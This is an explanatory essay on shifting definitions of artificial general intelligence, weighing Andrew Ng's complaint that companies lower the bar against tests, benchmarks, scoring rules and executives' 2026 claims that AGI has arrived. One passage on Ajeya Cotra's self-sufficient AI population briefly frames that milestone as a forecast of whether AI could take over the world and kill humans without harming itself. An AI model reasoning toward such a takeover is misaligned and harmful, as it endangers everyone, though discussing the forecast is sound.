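# Lowering the bar for AGI and its effect on public expectations, investment and career choices

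## What AGI has meant, and the complaint that the bar is being lowered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can take on any intellectual task a person can, unlike a program built for one task, such as playing chess. For years, mainly a small group of researchers used the term, and their vagueness about what it covered did little harm. Large AI companies have since made AGI their stated goal, and in 2026 some executives said it had been achieved.

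Much of the disagreement about such statements arises because speakers have different bars in mind. Under the human-level definition, a system counts as AGI only if it matches a person across the whole range of cognitive tasks. A lower bar is any definition that a system can meet without doing so, for instance by setting a record on a test or producing a business result. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that companies use lower bars while the public, students and executives still hear the older meaning, and that people make bad decisions as a result. Others worry that a bar too high for any system to clear could hide how fast AI is advancing.

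### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "AGI" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race between great powers. By advanced AGI he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace human intelligence at almost any stage of industrial or military work. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a human mind, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. The first definition was therefore already about work, although critics now tend to treat work-based definitions as a recent dilution. Gubrud's bar was high because it covered nearly all work at once.

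The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel said he thought this title too edgy because narrow AI is real too. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but according to Goertzel in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, that name implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

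Goertzel never thought the new term was precise. He wrote that no real system will be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. The term was also never purely academic. The publisher's note for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* describes Goertzel as the head of two software firms, already at work on commercialising AGI technology.

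Mainstream companies took up AGI later. Ng himself, then a professor at Stanford, proposed to Google in 2010 that it train large neural networks on vast amounts of data, and suggested this could lead to AGI. According to TIME, talk of AGI could get someone labelled a kook at the time, whereas technology companies now rename their engineers "AGI scientists".

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the meaning of AGI narrowed in steps. At first the term covered anything a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field limited it to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" tasks among those. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically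 valuable work".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regards this as a retreat. In May 2023 he defined AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and about as resourceful and reliable as a human's, or more so, and both Goertzel and Legg agreed with the wording. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus objects that an economic definition drops the flexibility, because engineers could in principle replace every job one at a time, each with its own specialised system, without building anything general.

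This is a good objection to the definition, but the meaning of AGI has not steadily loosened over time. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, five years before it described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", the phrase that Marcus prefers. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender go further and deny that the term ever had a precise meaning. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they write that definitions vary in ways that mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them, and they note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". If they are right, there was never a fixed bar to lower. Ng's complaint can still hold, because it depends on a gap between what a speaker means today and what a listener understands, not on what the founders of the field meant.

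### Ng's two letters

Ng cofounded the online course company Coursera and founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. He writes a regular letter in its newsletter, *The Batch*. He first argued on 17 January 2024, in *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2024), that new scientific definitions of loaded words can mislead the public even when the definitions are reasonable. His example was self-awareness. Suppose engineers define a robot as self-aware if it can recognise itself in a mirror. This seems a natural test, and such a robot is not very hard to build. When somebody builds one, the press can report a self-aware robot, and readers who never saw the definition will take the word in its usual sense.

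Ng was describing a real case. In late 2011 TheCorpora, the maker of a small wheeled robot named Qbo, posted a video of the robot in front of a mirror. The clip spread so widely that the company added an explanation. Qbo was in the mode it used for learning ordinary objects. It picked out its reflection, an engineer taught it that this object was "Myself", and the software filed the images under that label. The remark "Oh. This is me. Nice" was one of several stored replies for the label. Biologists give animals a harder task. In some versions they put a spot of dye on the animal's forehead and watch whether it uses the mirror to find and remove the spot, without anyone telling it what it is looking at.

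One headline nonetheless said that the robot "Passes Mirror Test, Is Therefore Self-Aware". Marketplace's *Qbo robots* (2012) invited readers to meet robots "that are self-aware", but the passage it quoted from another outlet said only that the researchers had "simulated self-awareness". Other journalists were more careful. The Mary Sue's *This Robot Recognizes Itself in a Mirror* asked whether this made Qbo self-aware and said the short answer was "no".

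The episode supports part of Ng's point, since some journalists did use a grand term for a very modest result. Ng cites no evidence on whether their readers came to believe the machine was self-aware. The comparison with AGI is also loose in one respect. TheCorpora explained in detail how modest its experiment was, and journalists exaggerated it, whereas large claims about AGI often come from the head of the company.

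Ng believed that most people, himself included, took AGI to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and he thought this was at least decades away. That made it tempting to choose an easier definition and declare success. In 2024 he was only warning of this temptation, and he allowed that a careful, widely accepted definition could give the field a useful milestone.

Two years later he said that it had happened. Ng (2026) wrote in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that businesses that talk of reaching AGI within a few quarters usually justify this with "a much lower bar". He said this misleads high-school students, who avoid certain fields because they think AGI will soon make study there pointless, and chief executives, who choose projects on the assumption that AI will be more capable in one or two years than is at all likely. Inflated hopes in earlier decades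 ended in "AI winters", when disappointment cut interest and funding, and he feared that an investment bubble could bring on another. As a remedy he proposed the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge gives the machine several days of remote work that is not announced in advance.

Ng reports impressions and gives no data. He does not say how many students or executives he has in mind, or name a project that failed. That January he repeated the charge in an interview at Davos, again describing what he had seen. Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises the interview.

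Ng's closest thing to evidence is a pair of anecdotes in his letter *Don't Believe The Hype!* (12 November 2025). An 18-year-old preparing for college had emailed him, afraid that by graduation AI would leave him no meaningful work and he would live on a universal basic income. Ng also knew venture capitalists who were scared to fund start-ups that build applications on top of AI models, in case the model companies wiped them out. Both anecdotes show real anxiety, but neither fits the complaint very well. Ng's account of the email doesn't connect the student's fear to a company with a loose definition of AGI, and the student could equally have got it from someone who sincerely expects human-level AI within a few years. The investors were afraid of competition from better models, which they could be without holding any view about AGI.

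Ng also has a stake in this debate. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* lists his roles at DeepLearning.AI, Coursera and LandingAI, and students who think AGI makes learning pointless are unlikely to sign up for courses. His stake doesn't make him wrong, but it is another reason to look for numerical evidence.

Ng's own bar also shifts slightly. In his 2026 letter, he writes that the public expects AGI to do "most or all knowledge work". In a February 2026 interview reported by PYMNTS, he also requires AGI to be able to learn to drive a truck. A system could do most knowledge work without ever driving, so the size of the gap that worries Ng depends on which standard the public has in mind.

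### Benchmarks, harnesses and jagged capability

Claims to have reached AGI often rest on a benchmark, a test with set tasks and a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. The computer scientist François Chollet released a well-known one, ARC-AGI, in 2019. The system sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid and has to produce a new grid that completes the pattern. Ng objects to treating such scores as evidence of general ability. He argues that benchmark makers nearly always fix the tasks in advance, so developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set of tasks covers only a small part of intelligence. David Rein, a researcher at the testing organisation Model Evaluation and Threat Research, told Science News that companies' benchmark results are reasonable for comparing one model with another but reveal little about ability in the real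 world.

A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which decides what memory and tools it has. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which the system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Quoting only one of these scores can make the model look either well short of the mark or nearly perfect. The standard harness has the advantage of treating every company's model alike, but the adapter is closer to how a person would take the test, since a person would remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

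AI systems are also far more uneven in ability than people. Researchers call a system's capability jagged when it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Science News gave the example of models in early 2025 that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Ng wrote that November that he would not trust a leading model by itself to prioritise his calendar or order his lunch. Such examples go out of date quickly. Gubrud had expected something like this in 1997, when he guessed that real systems would be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

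Jaggedness can mislead people even when nobody mentions AGI. A person who can answer doctoral-level questions can nearly always count letters and manage a calendar, so someone who hears that an AI can do the first will tend to assume it can do the other two.

### The argument in five links

Ng's argument is a causal one. It has five links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **A speaker uses a lower bar.** The evidence is the wording of public statements and contracts, compared with the human-level definition. The awkward cases are claims with no definition attached. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of AGI as having arrived in September 2026, neither specified a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out. A speaker like that may have lowered the bar, or may honestly believe that AI has cleared the high one.
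2. **The audience keeps the ordinary meaning.** Ng says only that the public "likely" thinks of AGI as he does. Surveys can check, ideally by asking people to explain the term in their own words. They may find that many people attach no meaning to it, in which case there is no older meaning to mislead them.
3. **The audience's expectations shift.** This calls for an experiment. Researchers could show one group an AGI claim with its bar spelled out and another group the same claim without it, then ask both what they expect AI to do in five years. Without a comparison of this sort, nobody can separate the effect of the claim from that of using a chatbot every day.
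4. **People act on the new expectations.** Here the evidence is in enrolment records, company budgets and market prices. All of these move for other reasons as well. A student may drop computer science because recent graduates cannot find jobs, without a thought for AGI.
5. **The action proves costly because the expectation was wrong.** This takes a record of how things turned out and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. For an executive who plans one or two years ahead, the answer comes soon. For an 18-year-old choosing a degree it may take decades.

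The fifth link is harder to establish than it looks, because AI can reduce demand for an occupation without being AGI by anyone's definition. A student who avoids a field because "AGI is coming" could be right that demand for it will shrink, even if they are wrong about AGI.

The chain's length also makes it fragile. If each link held independently in four cases out of five, the whole chain would hold in about one in three. The third and fourth links do not support Ng's complaint on their own, because a sincere and accurate forecast of human-level AI would also change what people expect and study, without misleading anyone. His complaint depends on the misunderstanding in the first link and the loss in the last.

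A very high bar for AGI could also mislead people. Ng, who sets such a bar, said in a November 2025 letter that AGI is decades away. An office clerk who takes AGI to mean "AI that could do my job" might conclude that the job is safe for decades and put off retraining. But a system that never learns to drive a truck might still do the clerk's work. Ng urged young people in the same letter to learn to build with AI, so he was not encouraging complacency. Whether his readers remember that advice or only the timeline is an open question, and answering it takes the same kinds of evidence as finding out how students interpret a company's AGI claim.

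## The main definitions compared

Judging whether a company has lowered the bar for AGI requires comparing its definition with others. Definitions differ in what they count (paid work, mental abilities or speed of learning), whom they compare the AI with, and how anyone could test it. A company could satisfy the wording of some definitions without building what most people would imagine AGI to be.

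### Economic definitions

The definition in OpenAI's charter is demanding if read literally. AGI must be "highly autonomous", which rules out a tool that needs a person to check each step, and it must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so an AI that works only through a computer might not qualify.

The word "most" is ambiguous because it could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and an AI does nine of them better than the worker. The AI outperforms people at 90% of tasks but can't take over any job, because each job still needs a person for the tenth task. A company that wanted to announce AGI quickly would therefore count tasks rather than jobs.

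The definition should also specify the date of the work it covers. Farm machines now outperform people at most of what people did for a living in 1800, but they aren't considered intelligent. The bar stays fixed if "work" means the jobs of 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, but it rises each time AI takes over a task if "work" means whatever people are still paid to do.

Some critics reject economic value as a yardstick. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that using it reduces complicated scientific and social questions to money. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. The iPhone is a better objection to a profit threshold, such as the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, than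 to OpenAI's charter, since no phone outperforms people at most work.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, accepted a much narrower economic definition of AGI in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could essentially do Huang's job, which, according to TechSpot, Fridman took to include starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang thought AI could already do this, and added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." According to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell*, Huang would still count an AI whose app caught on and made $1 billion, even if the business closed soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that few AI researchers agree with this definition.

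This bar is too high in that nearly all humans would fail it, since almost nobody has founded a billion-dollar company. It is also too low, because one success is enough and software can try many times. If an AI-run start-up had a one in 10,000 chance of catching a craze and reaching that value, someone who launched 10,000 independent ones would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and the failures would not count against the claim. Fridman's question also left open how much help the AI could have from people.

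### The remote-worker definition

Ng's Turing-AGI Test also concerns work, but it tests whether an AI can learn and do a job. It revises the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a judge chatting with it by text cannot tell it from a person. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran Turing's test, did well by imitating human typing errors. More recent programs can do well with few such tricks. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in a test there in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

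In Ng's version, the subject is either an AI or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software, but no webcam. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the job as well as the skilled professional.

The training period is the best part of the design. No professional is good at every job, so it would be unfair to expect an AI to know every job in advance, but a capable person can learn a new one. An AI that knows a lot about call centres in general would fail if it could not learn a particular company's refund policy on Monday and apply it on Wednesday.

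The judge keeps the job secret beforehand so that developers can't tune a model to it, as they do with published tests. They could still train a model on every common type of remote job, but this would do little harm, because a company that managed it would have built something close to what Ng wants to detect. The drawbacks of secrecy are that nobody can compare the results if each company's AI faces a different job, and that a job is no longer secret once a judge has used it.

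Ng does not say how many jobs the AI must pass, how many judges there are, or whether they know which subject is the machine, and these details determine how hard his test is. If one pass is enough, a company could claim AGI by finding a lenient judge and doing well at call-centre work. If the AI must pass any job that any judge can devise, somebody will probably always find one that it fails. An organiser could avoid both extremes by drawing, say, 30 remote jobs at random and publishing the share on which the AI matched the professional. Even then, the test would not cover in-person work, or the truck driving that Ng has elsewhere required of AGI.

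### The human-level definition

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to turn the human-level definition into a measurement. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a "well-educated adult" in both breadth and depth of mental ability. They say they are not trying to predict which jobs AI will automate.

The framework relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. One standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and build ten domains from the rest:

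- mathematics
- reading and writing
- general knowledge
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information while it is in use
- long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information
- long-term memory retrieval, the ability to recall things fluently without making them up
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed at simple mental tasks

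Each domain is worth 10% of the total. The questions are often easy for people, such as whether two nonsense words rhyme or what the main conflict was in a film the AI watched last weekend.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine out of ten for general knowledge. It got zero for long-term memory storage because it could not retain what it had learned in one conversation for later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, so the 57% is not a score for the models of late 2026. The framework is a list of tasks, not an automatic test, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders could reach different totals.

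Many people who meet the informal definition of a "well-educated adult" would not get the perfect score that the formal definition requires. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not anyone with a degree. Calculus is worth two points, so a graduate who has forgotten it cannot score more than 98%.

A developer can also raise the score easily by training on questions very similar to the test, which graders can counter by rewording them. It is harder to decide how to treat workarounds. A model that can't store memories can instead reread a huge amount of text each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of general ability. However, people also keep diaries and look things up. According to *Definitional alignment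 before capability alignment* (2026), the framework leaves graders to choose the memory conditions and does not specify whether it is enough for a model to perform only when prompted. A grader who counts an attached notebook as memory could therefore award points that another would withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such workarounds to fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. Ng's test, which lasts several days, would be one way to check this.

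Some psychologists, including Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, reject the whole approach. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she says "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly, and she thinks abilities like these can work against each other. If she is right, a total out of 100 combines abilities that do not belong on one scale, though the ten separate scores could still be useful.

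### How a scoring rule moves the bar

Suppose a system gets 100% in nine of the ten domains and 0% in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores multiplied together, is 0%, because multiplying by zero gives zero. The choice of mean therefore determines whether the same system looks almost finished or worthless.

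Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. They warn about this very example, comparing such a system to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the total. The method uses a family of averages that depend on a number *p*:

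average = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten domain scores. When *p* is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls this average a measure of coherence.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
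|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | about 38% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report, and gives its geometric mean as 16%. A single zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would cut the 16% to about 8%. The coherence score is much less sensitive to this choice, and would fall only from 24% to about 22% with a true zero.

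The averaging rule matters far more here than the weights. GPT-5 would have scored 63% if Hendrycks and colleagues had left out memory storage, and 52% if they had counted it twice. One could also apply the stricter rule within each domain. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati's weighted geometric mean of the skills in that domain is only 19%, because GPT-5 got zero for adapting to rules it had to infer from feedback.

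The strict rule may still be wrong. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean zero, although deaf people clearly have general intelligence. Fourati argues that one severe weakness can hold back a whole system. This is plausible for memory, which nearly every long task needs, but much less so for judging musical pitch. Any single total depends on an unstated decision about which abilities are essential, and neither formula provides a basis for that decision.

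Fourati cites results from outside tests as support. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning test. Two near matches between different scales are weak evidence, because a harder or easier puzzle test would have matched a different formula.

### Learning efficiency and graded levels

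François Chollet, cofounder of the ARC Prize, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. He judges a system by how little experience it needs to learn something, not by how much it already knows. The ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, uses this definition, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, includes it in a list of rival definitions. The definition itself does not refer to human ability, but the tests consist of puzzles that people can solve without special training.

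A developer can make the test easier to pass by generating thousands of similar puzzles and training on them. The skill is then less new, and a high score shows practice as much as quick learning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think ARC has in practice become one more benchmark for companies to chase, with extra media attention. The definition also does not address breadth. An AI that learned every grid puzzle from two examples but could not learn to write a letter would score very well on the test, though hardly anyone would call it general.

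In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale with six levels instead of a single bar. Scientific American lists the levels as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The team also separated narrow systems from general ones, so a chess program could be superhuman without being AGI. It rated ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as "emerging AGI", the level for systems that are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

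With the scale, speakers at least have to say which level they mean. But the team did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human skill levels. The labels are also easy to misuse, since a company whose model matches an unskilled person could truthfully advertise "emerging AGI" and let customers overlook the word "emerging". DeepMind's simpler definitions also differ from one another. Toner lists one from the company that requires human-level ability at "most cognitive tasks" and one from its head, Demis Hassabis, that requires "all the cognitive capabilities" of humans.

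Later schemes also use separate steps. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could carry out all of AI research without people, and another could do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than a person. These milestones have no fixed order, so an AI that could engineer a pandemic might still be bad at remembering what someone told it yesterday. Four academics who think AGI is already here propose a graded scheme with three tiers of evidence.

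### The case that AGI already exists

In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They reject four further demands that they think are unfair. In their view, AGI does not have to be perfect or good at everything, because no person is, and it does not have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

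Johnson summarises the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that leading language models already meet the first two tiers, and they say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

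They answer many objections by comparing models with people. They respond to the objection that models state falsehoods confidently by noting that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models also learn from far more data than children do, but they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. This last reply also answers Chollet. It works for chess, whose rules stay the same, but less well for a job whose procedures change every month, because learning quickly is part of doing that job well.

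Ng says that companies set the bar for AGI too low, whereas Chen and colleagues say that industry leaders often set it too high. In their view, these leaders judge intelligence by profitability, and so demand perfect reliability, instant learning or great discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person.

In a discussion on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, some philosophers thought the commentary's bar for AGI moved during the argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition refers to human cognitive tasks, some of which involve controlling a body. When critics raise those tasks, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring them is biased towards humans, although their own definition contains that bias. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

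Tim Maudlin's objection is about evidence. An enormous table that stores a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would think it intelligent. Maudlin argues that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we know they produce it in roughly the way we do. He compares judging intelligence by behaviour to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is enough unless you know that many people have been making imitation fruit.

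Maudlin's point about evidence still holds, even though the table is a poor model of what AI does today, because a system that proves a new theorem has no stored proof to look up. The point fits well with jaggedness, since an olympiad medal is much weaker evidence of other abilities in an AI than in a person. The expert tier consists largely of things language models do unusually well, so it is weak support for a claim about "almost all" cognitive tasks.

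Marcus, who is also one of Hendrycks' coauthors, answered the commentary with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in a short reply in Nature and a longer version. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that developers can train for benchmarks without achieving that competence. They cite a study of medical models that still gave correct answers when key information was missing, which suggests that the models were not using the information as a doctor would. The models also became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

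They also argue that the same output can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even ones they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. In an experiment on judging news sources, language models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

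The news experiment is the more useful of the two examples because overconfidence is a difference in behaviour that matters to anyone relying on the answer. Their general argument about processes is harder to reconcile with the history they cite. The 2007 definition they cite, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence by performance, as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people at work, so the original meaning was less purely cognitive than they suggest.

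Other parts of the reply are even weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take modest economic effects as a sign that AI lacks general intelligence, but firms can be slow to adopt a very capable system. They also play down AI's proofs of some open mathematical problems as fast recombination of known techniques, an argument weakened by AI systems' later proofs of much harder theorems. A better argument is that current models depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept that models do not form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked and could still count as intelligent.

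Memory illustrates what divides the two sides. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. Such a patient can still reason and talk, and Duffy would not deny them general intelligence. But an employer could hardly train them over several days as a call-centre operator. If AGI means a kind of mind that ordinary people also have, allowing for serious gaps, Chen and colleagues make a fair case. They don't show, however, that AI can do almost everything a person can do, which their definition requires and which matters to someone choosing a career.

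### Jaggedness, and proposals to replace the term

Toner explains that such disputes have become so hard to settle because AI capability is jagged, and AI may meet one definition many years before another. If AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. Toner compares AGI to a cloud. People far away can point at it and be roughly understood, but AI has now entered the cloud, and people pointing at "AGI" may be pointing in different directions.

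Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but well below human level in most ways. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* starts from a similar observation but concludes that AGI already exists. It compares leading AI models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though today's computers far exceed it. On this view, a system can be general while still being fairly weak.

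Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. They warn that a shared word gives an "illusion of consensus" when people actually disagree about values, and they list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone, including variety of tasks and success with unfamiliar data. They recommend several specific goals instead of a single broad one. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but this goal is at least as vague as AGI and even easier for a company to claim.

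Toner would rather people named the event they mean, such as AI doing all AI research by itself or becoming as adaptable as a person. For AI far beyond today's, Toner accepts "superintelligence", which is also vague but still describes something distant. Switching to that word may only postpone the problem, since companies can also lower the bar for superintelligence as AI gets closer to it. OpenAI seems to be relying less on the term "AGI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles put less emphasis on AGI than its charter did.

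The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that "AGI" now "practically begs to be watered down" and proposes a milestone that would be very hard to fake, a self-sufficient AI population. This would be a collection of AI systems, chips, power plants, factories and robots that could keep reproducing itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI would have to mine materials, repair buildings and eventually invent new technology. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years of early 2026 and is more likely than not within ten.

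No one can test this milestone directly, and Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows whether the AI could manage without them. The milestone depends on how widely companies deploy AI and robots as well as on what the AI can do. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage because the milestone is meant for forecasting whether AI could take over the world, and AI that still needed people to run power stations would harm itself by killing them.

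The milestone is much less helpful for a student or an office worker, because AI could do most computer-based jobs long before it could run a mine or build a chip factory. A concrete milestone prevents misunderstanding only if it concerns the decision the listener has to make.

The table below compares the definitions on the four points.

| Definition | What it counts | Compared with | How to test it | How to meet it cheaply |
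|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, with no skill level given | Measure AI and workers across the economy | Count tasks instead of whole jobs, or ignore the need for autonomy |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | One business success | The founder of a technology company | Check the company's value and who ran it | Launch thousands of start-ups and point to the lucky one |
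| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Learning and doing a remote job | A skilled professional | Give several days of unannounced training and work | Pass one easy job with a friendly judge |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains of mental ability | A well-educated adult | Grade the AI on adapted psychological tests | Train on similar questions, or let high scores hide a zero |
| Chollet and the ARC Prize | Efficiency in learning new skills | People, through the choice of puzzles | Set unfamiliar puzzles | Practise on thousands of similar puzzles |
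| DeepMind's levels | Performance and generality | People, from unskilled to the very best | Choose a range of tasks and measure human skill on them | Reach the "emerging" level and advertise "AGI" |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad and deep cognitive ability | An individual person | Gather evidence in three tiers | Choose evidence from the AI's strongest subjects |
| Cotra's self-sufficient population | Survival and growth without people | No one | Check whether any part of the supply chain still needs people | Overlook the few jobs that people still do |

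## Who has declared AGI, and by what bar

Ng's argument begins with the claim that speakers use a lower bar for AGI. Most of the public record comes from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief executive Sam Altman. The record also includes a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the term had financial consequences for almost seven years.

### Huang's changing bar

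In 2024 Huang suggested that a machine might count as AGI if it could pass any test people gave it, which he thought possible within five years. Charles Fadel, the founder of the Center for Curriculum Redesign, calls this definition a "cheapening" of the term because passing tests is not the same as doing real work. He compares such a machine to a cleaning liquid, which can clean a surface but does not understand what cleaning a house involves.

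Whether the bar was low depends on what Huang meant by "any test". It was low if he meant existing exams and benchmarks, which developers can prepare for. But a machine that passed every test anyone could devise, including the several days of unfamiliar work in Ng's Turing-AGI Test, would meet almost any standard for AGI.

Huang went from forecasting AGI to declaring it on 23 March 2026. *NVIDIA Says AGI Is Here* quotes him telling Lex Fridman, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." His bar this time was an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as evidence, and imagined agents designing influencers or running online communities. He also said that an AI could not run Nvidia, so he was claiming only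 that it could run a much smaller company.

There was no documented case of an AI meeting even this bar. In September, six months after Huang's declaration, the technology analyst Gil Luria said that an AI could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this was "a hypothetical" until somebody saw one (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

TechSpot reports that on an earnings call on 26 August, Huang described the AGI milestone as senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI "for certain tasks" is a contradiction under the human-level definition. Huang's main point was that AI already made money and that more computing power would make more.

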